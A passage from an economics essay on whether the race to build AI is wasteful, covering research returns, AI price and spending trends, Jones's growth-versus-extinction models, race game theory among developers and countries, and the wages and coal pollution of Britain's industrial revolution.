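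On balance, markets seem to do too little research. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring The Social Return To R&D*, estimated conservatively that the best level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level. Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, added duplicated work and the profits that new products take from old ones to their model. They still found that markets typically do too little research, except when duplication was extremely strong and interest rates were very high.

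These are good reasons to expect too little research in general. They are weaker evidence about a race between a few companies that build similar models, because a developer can earn less than its invention is worth to society and still earn more than society gains from having it sooner. Suppose a new kind of model is worth 1,000 a month to users, and its maker keeps 2% of that, or 20 a month. If beating a rival by one month wins the market for five years, the maker collects 1,200, but society gains only 1,000 from having the model a month sooner. If the lead is one week, the maker still collects 1,200 and society gains about 230.

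Leads in AI seem to be much shorter than five years. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A maker that earned 20 a month for a year would collect 240, far less than a month's head start is worth to society. But Epoch AI also concludes that a company can't rely on a fixed level of capability and faces pressure to keep building better models. Rapid imitation makes each prize smaller, but it also starts the next race sooner.

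### Falling prices and three trillion dollars

Recent price declines fit the view that users get most of the gains. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of about 3-fold and 25-fold on two mathematics tests, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold in token prices (the charge per small piece of text), depending on the performance level.

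If prices fall 13-fold a year, work that costs a user $13 today will cost $1 next year. A company with no rivals would have much less reason to pass that saving on. But if companies sell below cost, part of the users' gain may come from investors. The gains also may not reach workers, whose wages lagged behind output for decades in early industrial Britain.

Spending is rising even as prices fall. ITHome's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛* reports Bloomberg's count of future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which totalled more than $3 trillion in late October 2026. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's commitments were nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. The total includes some consumer hardware and content licences, and some payments stretch over 30 years, so it is a poor measure of the companies' annual spending on AI.

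Some of this looks like Loury's race. *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who thinks the large cloud companies see AI computing as a "winner-take-all or winner-takes-most market" and that "none of them is willing to lose." But a data centre that serves customers is no more a duplicate than a second bakery is. Duplication arises when companies pay separately to train models that can do much the same things. If five companies each spend $10 billion on such a model, up to $40 billion of the $50 billion total is duplication, but the spending also gives users five competing sellers.

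Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. To estimate waste from such figures, someone would have to separate the spending on training from the spending on serving customers, and then separate training that repeats a rival's work from training that finds something new. The $3 trillion is therefore consistent with both a wasteful race and companies expecting a great many customers.

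### Growth against the risk of extinction

None of these calculations includes the chance that AI kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones modeled that chance together with AI's benefits to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. Barnett relied on this model to argue that AI poses a choice about risk rather than a commons problem.

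The answer depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With $\gamma = 1$ (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. With $\gamma = 2$, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never exceed a fixed limit, however much a person consumes.

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate $g$ and brings a chance $\delta$ of extinction. Let $v$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is worth continuing as long as

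$$\delta v \le g.$$

Jones puts $v$, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the risk is at first equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while the growth is worth 10%, so society goes ahead. As people grow richer, they have more to lose, so $v$ rises, and society stops when it reaches 10.

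With log utility, society stops after 40 years. The total extinction risk by then is 33%, and people are 55 times richer if they survive. With $\gamma = 2$, society stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss from the danger is 12% from the beginning, so society never starts, whatever $\gamma$ is. Opposite policies can therefore follow from two risk estimates that many people would struggle to tell apart.

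The second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that is worth accepting:

| $\gamma$ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

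For $\gamma$ of 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than greater wealth, because their value doesn't run into the ceiling. The effect of discounting the future less depends on whether AI also lengthens lives. If it doesn't, Jones finds that the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would reject that.

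Jones's model can't rule out a commons problem, because it has only one decision-maker. Adding a rival to the version with $\gamma = 2$ shows where Barnett and Shulman disagree. In that version, well-being is 325 without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Suppose the owner of the winning company gets infinite consumption and everyone else gets 10% growth. An owner whose refusal would prevent AI compares 350 with 325 and accepts a risk of up to 7.1%. Society's limit is 4.9%, so the private and social limits are close, much as Barnett expects.

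If a rival will build AI anyway, the owner compares 350 with 341.7 and accepts up to 2.4% of additional risk to win. The rival can then accept up to 2.4% more. Ten such steps raise the total risk from zero to 21%, which neither owner would choose if the alternative were no AI.

The heads of AI companies are already rich, so in this model they should be even less willing than this owner to take large risks for money. Those who knowingly take such risks probably care about something else, such as power, or expect a rival to take the same risks anyway. Barnett's remaining explanation is that most heads of AI companies think the risk is small.

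### The price of a two-year delay

If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would mean about 40 million more deaths in a population of eight billion. Delay would also postpone the extra income from AI. Jones's second model can be extended to compare these losses with the benefit of the year or two of testing that Shulman describes.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, but carries a 10% risk of extinction at adoption. With $\gamma = 2$, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to 9.1% or less. With log utility, the delay has to lower the risk to about 8.1%. Two years of testing would have to remove between a tenth and a fifth of the risk, which doesn't seem a very demanding standard for people who think the risk is 10%.

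Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reach the opposite conclusion, because a two-year delay for testing would do more harm than good even if the testing removed the danger completely. The same is true of any risk below about 1.3% with $\gamma = 2$, or 2.2% with log utility. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extends Jones's model, was corrected for a code error in August 2025 and now likewise reports that the best policy includes a pause for some values.

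This supports Barnett's claim that much of the disagreement over pace is about facts, but developers who believe the higher estimates still face the coordination problem.

### Disasters that are missing from the data

The main reply to the optimistic case is that its best evidence comes from ordinary innovation. Economists necessarily estimate the returns to research from years in which no invention destroyed civilisation. For example, a line of research that returned a net gain of 4 every year but had a 1% yearly chance of causing a loss of 1,000 would lose 6 a year on average. Yet there is a 61% chance that 50 years of data would contain no disaster, and an economist who studied those years would recommend more of the research.

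*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending the risk justifies. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could in principle remove. This justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Across a wide range of assumptions, the justified spending averages more than 8% of GDP, and in most cases it is at least 1%.

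One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly half of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast in February 2026 for their combined capital spending that year. Jones gets these results without giving any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

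The figures depend on guesses about how much the spending would reduce the risk. When the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount in Jones's model can be zero. The model also assumes that AI will arrive, so it supports more spending on safety but not necessarily slower development. A country could double its AI research, as the estimates for ordinary innovation suggest it should, and still spend far too little on making AI safe.

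## The view that developers could agree to hold back

Some people who think the AI race is dangerous believe developers could choose not to race. They see the race as a stag hunt, in which a developer that trusted its rivals to hold back would want to hold back too. Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, argued this in an August 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### How likely a disaster has to be

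In Papenhausen's model, two players each choose whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, a disaster follows with probability $q$ and costs each player $D$. Otherwise the builder gains $W$ and the other player loses $W$. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first, so the gains and losses from the contest cancel out on average. One player's expected payoffs are:

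| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | $0$ | $-(1-q)W - qD$ |
| Builds | $(1-q)W - qD$ | $-qD$ |

If the rival holds back, building is better only when $(1-q)W$ is greater than $qD$, which rearranges to

$$q < \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If the rival builds, the risk of disaster is $q$ whether or not the player also builds, but building gives the player an even chance of winning. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

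If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good ($D = 9W$), the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Papenhausen was replying partly to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash had pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A side that holds back therefore can't retaliate, and Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, the threshold is 50% only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose, because a player can lose only if the rival builds.

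Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, and Papenhausen infers that cooperation should be possible given the company leaders' own estimates. That also depends on how bad they think a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. At a risk of 10%, restraint is stable only if they think a disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 25%, more than three times. A commenter under the essay points out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see getting it as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. For that person, the value of winning, $W$, could be enormous.

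The model also leaves out benefits that reach both sides whoever wins, such as better medicine. Suppose success brings each player an extra $W$ from these benefits, and $D$ is still $9W$. Below a risk of 10%, both players prefer a race to having no superintelligence, so racing isn't a tragedy for them. Between 10% and 18% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint becomes stable only above 18%. But these thresholds apply only if holding back is permanent. A temporary pause gives up less of the shared benefit, so it would be stable at lower risk.

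### The two developers again

The earlier example of two developers has the same switch in it. The prize was 100, a disaster cost each developer 200, and hurrying was the dominant strategy. If a disaster costs each of them 400 and nothing else changes, one developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 41 | −20.4 |
| Hurries | 30.4 | −4 |

A developer now does best by being careful if its rival is careful, because the harm exceeds 267.5, the level above which the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

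Hurrying is still best against a rival that hurries, so a developer has to judge how likely its rival is to be careful. If it puts that chance at $p$, being careful gains it 10.6 with probability $p$ and loses it 16.4 otherwise. It should therefore be careful only if $p$ is above 61%. The confidence it needs falls quickly as the harm rises:

| Cost of a disaster to each developer | Confidence needed in the rival's care |
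|---|---|
| 200 | No level is enough |
| 300 | 88% |
| 400 | 61% |
| 600 | 32% |
| Above 1,220 | None |

In the last row, being careful is best even against a rival that hurries, because a second hurried developer raises the risk from 10% to 12%. In Papenhausen's model, a second builder adds nothing to the risk, so holding back against a rival that builds is best only if doom is certain.

### Racing without having to

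Papenhausen credits Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, with making the point earlier. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes a game in which building costs 1, a disaster costs everyone 10, and a lone builder who avoids disaster takes 10 from the other player. If building carries a 50% chance of disaster, a player gets 0 when both hold back and −1 for building alone. When the other player builds, holding back is worth −10 and building is worth −6. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither player would build even if the other did. Grace compares this last case to how the world coordinates on not eating sand, which requires no treaty because people know that eating sand is a bad idea.

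The fact that companies are racing doesn't show that they have to. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hauling huge wooden horses through their gates because enemy cities are doing the same, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Hauling in a horse isn't a good idea just because other cities are doing it. Mutual racing is an equilibrium of both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, so seeing companies race is no evidence for one over the other. It would be more informative to see how a company behaved once it was confident that its rivals had stopped.

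Grace goes further with a model in which caution is best even against a rival that puts everything into speed. An unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of any player's safety work also makes the rival's system safer. A player who works only on safety cannot win the race but gets the rival halfway to full safety. In her model, that is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. The result depends on the rival adopting much of the other player's safety research, which a company in a hurry might not do. Grace doubts that her models are very good and uses them mainly to show that intuition is a poor guide here.

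Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The tables above leave this out because they hold the rival's choice fixed. In the version of the example where a disaster costs 200, hurrying is dominant. But a developer that expected its rival to match whatever it did would expect 45 from being careful and 20 from hurrying, so it would be careful. It would make the same choice if it thought a match was at least 67% likely. However, the rival has to see the choice and respond before the race is over, so the argument is weaker for work that a company can hide.

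### RAND's model of two countries

The research organisation RAND has published a model that contains both games, despite its title. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets $A$ and the other gets a smaller benefit $B$. If either accelerates, both bear a cost $c$ for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability $x$, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

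$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c,$$

and if $c$ is the larger side, both countries keeping to the baseline is stable.

Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 20%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, a gain worth 30% of the difference between 100 and 20, or 24. So restraint is stable if the added danger harms each country by more than 24. The model assumes that AGI arrives whatever the countries do and that both benefit from it, so it is a better guide to an agreed pace than to a ban.

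Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the numbers are the same except that $c$ is 14, which is too low to make restraint stable in a single round. Suppose also that, before AGI arrives, each country earns 5 a round if both keep to the baseline and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 6. If each country would respond to any acceleration by accelerating in every later round, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 59%. Above that, too few rounds are likely to remain for the punishment to deter acceleration. Such an agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI seemed far off, and might fail as AGI came close.

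### What makes cooperation easier

In 2019 three researchers then at OpenAI asked what would help AI companies to cooperate on safety while they went on competing in other ways. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the same comparison that gave the 61% above. A company should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate. This yields five factors. The first, high trust, is that likelihood itself, and each of the other four is a change to one of the payoffs. Starting from the example with a harm of 400, a change of 10 in each payoff has these effects:

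| Factor | Change in payoff | Confidence needed (61% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: mutual care is worth more | 41 to 51 | 44% |
| Low exposure: being the only careful one costs less | −20.4 to −10.4 | 38% |
| Low advantage: hurrying alone gains less | 30.4 to 20.4 | 44% |
| Shared downside: mutual hurrying is worse | −4 to −14 | 38% |

The factors reinforce each other. A company that has more to gain from cooperating is easier to trust, and its rivals' trust makes cooperating more attractive to it. Distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues also note that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

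Regulation and liability change the payoffs. In the original example, a disaster costs 200 and being careful isn't worthwhile however much a developer trusts its rival. A fine of 10 for hurrying would make care worthwhile for a developer at least 69% sure that its rival will be careful. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible reason drug companies don't cut safety in a race to market is that regulators, courts and customers already penalize them for failures. Industry agreements have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues contrast Responsible Care, a scheme run by US chemical companies, with the better-regarded Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear scheme may do better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

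*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) examines when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. One survey had counted 84 such guidelines. The paper's model divides 100 researchers into groups. A researcher who follows the guidelines gives up a share of what they have. If too few members of a group follow them, there is some chance that everyone in the group suffers a loss. Researchers tend to copy whoever is doing better. Cooperation spreads more easily when researchers give up little by cooperating, when they think the risk of failure is high, and when the groups are small.

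Group size matters because it affects how often one researcher's choice changes the outcome. Suppose half of all researchers cooperate, a group needs half its members to do so, and each member loses half of what they have on average if the group fails. A researcher changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short. In a group of four, that happens 37.5% of the time, so cooperating is worthwhile if it means giving up less than about 19% of what the researcher has. In a group of twenty, it happens 18% of the time, and cooperating is worthwhile only below about 9%.

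LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that policy should aim at small, independent groups, such as single laboratories. That seems right for problems like biased hiring software, where a laboratory suffers much of the harm from its own failures. It works less well for a disaster that would hit everyone, because a careful laboratory would suffer from a careless one's mistake, so the relevant group is every developer. Nearly all of them may also have to cooperate. If all twenty members of a group had to cooperate and each of the others did so half the time, one member's choice would change the outcome in about one case in 524,000. Full cooperation could still hold once it existed, since each member's choice would then decide the outcome, but a field where developers cooperated only some of the time would be very unlikely to reach it.

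They also suggest that overstating the risks may do less harm than understating them, because people respond to the risk they perceive. This advice is doubtful if delay has major downsides. If people discovered the exaggeration, it would also damage the trust that cooperation needs.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) object in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* that the commons is the wrong metaphor. By "developer" they mean an employee. An employee who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities can raise the problem and risk being replaced, or keep quiet and keep the job. The conflict is between the employee, the employer and society, and nobody is overusing a shared resource. This fairly describes the employee's position, but it doesn't count against using the metaphor for companies. They themselves describe a second dilemma, in which a company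 that takes on the ethical burden alone falls behind its competitors.

One proposed remedy is a binding professional code like that of doctors, who can refuse unethical work knowing that their colleagues would refuse it too. Supporters argue that if no engineer would do such work, companies couldn't end up in a dilemma of their own. This would require nearly every capable engineer to accept the code, in every country where a company could hire. The code would also have to define which work was too dangerous, and engineers disagree about that.

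### Optimists and secret projects

The two-player games above all assume that both sides see the same risk. Suppose $D$ is $9W$ in Papenhausen's model, and one player puts the chance of disaster at 20% while the other puts it at 5%. The optimist expects to gain $0.5W$ by building alone, so builds regardless of what the other does. The pessimist expects to lose $1.8W$ in a race but $2.6W$ by standing aside while the optimist builds, so builds too. In her essay for Time, Grace pictures a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person thinks that a sprint might break the ice, but that Bob might go for it anyway, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

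The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is an optimist. If each independently has a 90% chance of judging the risk to be above the threshold, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two developers and 35% with ten. This resembles Polborn's result that the most reckless player sets the level of danger for everyone. However, an optimist too far behind to win might not matter much.

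Even so, the optimist in this example would rather that nobody built, because they expect to lose $0.45W$ from a race even at a 5% risk. They would sign an enforced agreement but would break one that relied on trust. If success also brings each side a shared benefit of $W$, the same optimist expects to gain $0.5W$ from a race and has no reason to sign. Disagreement about how widely the benefits of AI will spread could therefore block an agreement, just as disagreement about the danger could.

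Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Papenhausen quotes, thinks a safety treaty is fanciful for another reason. He argues that if a lead of a few months could be permanent, each side will fear that the other is about to break out of the agreement, and that "breakout" is too easy. The threshold did not include how bad losing would be, but that matters here. With a 20% risk and $D = 9W$, a player needs to be 44% sure that the other side is holding back before holding back too. If losing to a rival would be as bad as the disaster, the player needs to be 80% sure.

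Papenhausen accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, and Abraham and colleagues also think cooperation needs ways for each country to check on the other. But in a stag hunt the checks needn't be perfect. Suppose the developer that must be 61% sure its rival will be careful starts out only 50% sure. If an inspection always clears a careful rival and wrongly clears a hurried one 30% of the time, a clean result raises the developer's confidence to 77%, which makes being careful its best choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection would achieve nothing unless developers caught hurrying were penalized.

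## What the first industrial revolution did to workers

Britain's cotton industry is the usual historical test of whether workers gain when firms compete to replace them with machines. The weavers who made cloth by hand at home clearly lost. Economists still disagree about whether British workers as a whole lost too.

### From spinning to weaving

Machines took over spinning raw cotton into yarn before they took over weaving the yarn into cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. New machines cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, 1,000 around 1790 and 300 around 1795.

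Many people who had spun at home lost their work, and workers rioted against the machines in 1779. But the cheap yarn created more work for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn, so many spinners took it up. By later accounts, weavers in the 1780s and 1790s could earn 40 shillings in a four-day week. Automating one step of production had raised the demand for people in the next. Many economists of the time expected later machines to be just as painless.

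Weavers' pay then collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures, with pay in old pence per week:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their pay | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their pay | 121 | 124 |

Adjusted for prices, weavers' wages more than halved in fourteen years. A parliamentary inquiry in 1835 measured the fall by the amount of food a weaver's weekly pay could buy. Averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, that amount fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

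*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, attributes the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the power loom, a weaving machine used in factories. The timing suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813, and the early ones were hardly faster than handlooms. Yet average pay across the cotton industry had already dropped from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 by 1815. Overcrowding in the trade probably contributed, since the number of handloom weavers kept growing while their pay fell.

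The power loom matters more to what happened after 1820. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver working at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of these looms. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) notes that weavers' pay had fallen to 75 pence a week by 1830, the same as in 1770, erasing the gains that earlier machines had brought.

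Many weavers kept working at handlooms partly because factory jobs were scarce. Factories had only 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820, and owners preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Some weavers also hated the idea of a factory, since at home they had chosen their own hours and worked alongside their families. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that weavers held out against the power-loom sheds until poverty left them no choice. In 1820 factory workers earned 25 pence a week more than handloom weavers. That gap may partly measure what independence was worth to those who stayed, though many of them couldn't get a factory job.

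The number of handloom weavers didn't begin to fall until after 1831. It had dropped to 135,000 by 1839 and 3,000 by 1862. Someone who took up weaving at 15 in 1800, when the trade still paid well, was at least 46 when the decline began.

### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he took this back in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* quotes his new view that whatever raises a country's net revenue may also "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer."

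In Ricardo's example, a capitalist pays £13,000 a year in wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000 as profit and uses the remaining £13,000 to pay the next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. The capitalist is no poorer, and he will be content as long as the machine keeps earning him £2,000 a year. But he can now employ fewer than half as many workers at the old wage.

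Ricardo's argument differs from the layoff trap because his capitalist doesn't need his workers as customers. Employers look at net revenue, which is profit and rent, while workers live on the part of gross revenue that goes to wages. A machine can preserve net revenue while reducing the amount that goes to wages.

The example depends on the capitalist paying for the machine by cutting back on the goods that support workers. Ricardo thought that businesses more often bought machines gradually and out of new savings, which would do much less harm. He also expected cheaper goods to help capitalists save more and eventually hire more. He opposed government attempts to discourage machinery because the capital would go abroad and British workers would lose even more. Supporters of rapid AI development now make much the same argument about rival countries.

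Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed Ricardo's mind. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. In August 1819, troops attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester who were demanding political reform. The evidence is circumstantial. Ricardo's new reasoning resembles that of John Barton, whose argument he had read and rejected in 1817, so he may instead have reconsidered that argument.

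### Engels' pause

Handloom weavers were a small part of the British workforce. In 1845 Friedrich Engels made a broader accusation, that industrialists were growing rich while workers in general gained nothing. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that he was roughly right about the decades before he wrote:

| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker | 46% | 90% |
| Growth in the average real wage | 12% | 123% |

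Allen estimates that the annual return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the mid-nineteenth. The share of national income that went to profits roughly doubled.

Allen thinks this happened because new technology made capital scarce. Firms in early industrial Britain could seldom substitute workers for equipment or equipment for workers. If an invention lets each worker do the work of two, a factory needs nearly twice as much equipment to take full advantage of it. Britain's growing towns also needed houses and roads for every additional worker. So demand for capital rose, and the owners of capital collected most of the gain.

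High profits eventually corrected the shortage. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come from the owners of capital and land. Allen estimates that they saved according to

$$\frac{I}{Y} = 0.196\,\phi_K + 0.138\,\phi_T,$$

where $I/Y$ is the share of national income that went into investment, $\phi_K$ is the share that went to profits and $\phi_T$ the share that went to rent. With each share at 22%, roughly Allen's figures for the 1770s, the country invests about 7% of its income. With profits at 38% and rent at 12%, as around 1840, it invests about 9%. Capital caught up with technology in the middle of the century, and from then on wages grew along with output.

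Allen tested this in a simulation of the British economy. He set it up with the income shares of 1770 and 1860 but nothing from the years between, and it still reproduced the timing of the pause. When he removed population growth, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) also attributes wage stagnation to rapid population growth.

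Allen goes further and concludes that wages could not have kept pace with output, because capitalists needed the extra income to invest. This follows only if their saving habits were fixed. In his equation, capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and spent the rest. Britain could have had the same investment and higher wages if capitalists had spent less on themselves, though it isn't obvious what would have made them do so.

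### How much wages rose

Other economists have found much larger gains for workers. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in 1998 with new figures for wages and prices that removed most of that increase, and Allen relied mainly on Feinstein. Gregory Clark's later figures are optimistic again, as are those of Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Crafts sets out the rival estimates for 1780–1840:

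| Estimate | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, with his own price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Output per worker grew by about 38% over the same period according to the newer data that Crafts uses, compared with 46% in Allen's paper. So wages grew much less than output per worker, almost as much, or more, depending on whose wage figures are right.

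Much of the disagreement is about prices. Researchers have to decide what working families bought and how much the cost of items such as housing rose, and small changes add up over sixty years. Many records also list a day's pay but not the number of days worked. Humphries and Weisdorf avoid this problem by using the pay of workers hired for a whole year. But a higher yearly income is a smaller gain than it looks if people had to work more days to earn it.

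Crafts accepts Allen's wage figures but argues that they don't show a shift of income from workers to capitalists. Suppose a worker's money wage stays the same while the goods British workers make become 20% cheaper and the goods they buy don't change in price. The worker can buy no more than before, but the employer has to sell 25% more goods to pay the same wage. Labour's share of national income depends on the wage measured in the goods workers make, which Crafts calls the real product wage, divided by output per worker.

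British prices did move in this direction. Cotton cloth became much cheaper while food did not, and between 1801 and 1840 the price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44%. Part of the gain from the new machines therefore went to foreign customers. With prices treated this way, Crafts gets the following shares of national income:

| | 1770 | 1800 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 61.0% | 55.8% | 60.2% |
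| Land | 21.8% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Capital | 17.2% | 25.9% | 31.3% |

Profits grew mainly at the expense of landlords. Allen had earlier put labour's share of income in 1860 at only 44%. His later work, which used contemporary estimates of the incomes of different classes, put it at 57% in both 1798 and 1846, which supports Crafts. The claim that workers' share of income collapsed now looks weak, but the claim that their living standards improved slowly is better supported. Even on Crafts's figures, real wages, adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, rose by only 27% between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44%.

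Slow improvement isn't evidence that machines made workers in general poorer. Between 1770 and 1820 the British population grew by about 1.1% a year, more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts calculates from the earlier relationship between population and pay that the additional people would once have cut real wages by around 25%, but wages rose slightly.

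The timing of the rise in real wages is less disputed than its size. Acemoglu and Johnson note that even Clark's figures show little growth until well into the 1810s, while Allen's show little until the 1820s or later. Nearly everyone agrees that wages rose steadily from the second half of the 1830s. However, none of these series measures workers' loss of independence, and a family in an unhealthy town could earn more and still be worse off.

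### Cheap cloth and coal smoke

The fall in weavers' pay was mostly not a commons problem. When a mill owner installed another power loom, the price of cloth dropped slightly. If 240,000 weavers each sold one piece of cloth a week and the price fell by a penny, together they lost 240,000 pence a week and their customers saved the same amount. The weavers' loss was a pecuniary externality, a transfer to their customers, so the mill's lower costs were a net gain.

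That doesn't make the outcome fair. A penny probably mattered more to a weaver's family than to most buyers of cloth, and a planner who gave enough extra weight to weavers' losses might have slowed the adoption of the machines. But that is an objection to inequality rather than to waste. A stronger argument that the outcome was wasteful would start from weavers' limited chances to borrow or retrain. The argument about lost consumer demand fits cotton rather badly, because the industry exported so much of its cloth. By 1814–1816 cotton goods made up 42% of British exports.

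Coal smoke, by contrast, was a true externality. A factory got all the power from the coal it burned but shared the smoke with the whole town. There are no direct measurements of air pollution from the time, so *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy* (Beach and Hanlon, 2018) estimates each district's coal use from its industries and how much coal those industries normally burned. It uses wind patterns to separate the effect of smoke from other things that made industrial towns unhealthy. It finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in coal use raised infant mortality by 6–8% in 1851–1860, and that industrial coal explained about a third of the gap in death rates between town and country. The Economic History Society's *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* reports that coal smoke cut life expectancy by more than 5% in the most polluted cities, such as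 Manchester and Sheffield.

Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1981 that the cost of such conditions was trivial. According to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*, he reasoned that people chose to move to polluted towns and needed little extra pay to do so. That extra pay shows what migrants would accept, given what they knew and where else they could find work. It is a poor measure of the harm to infants, because they did not choose where to live and few parents can have known how much the smoke raised the risk.

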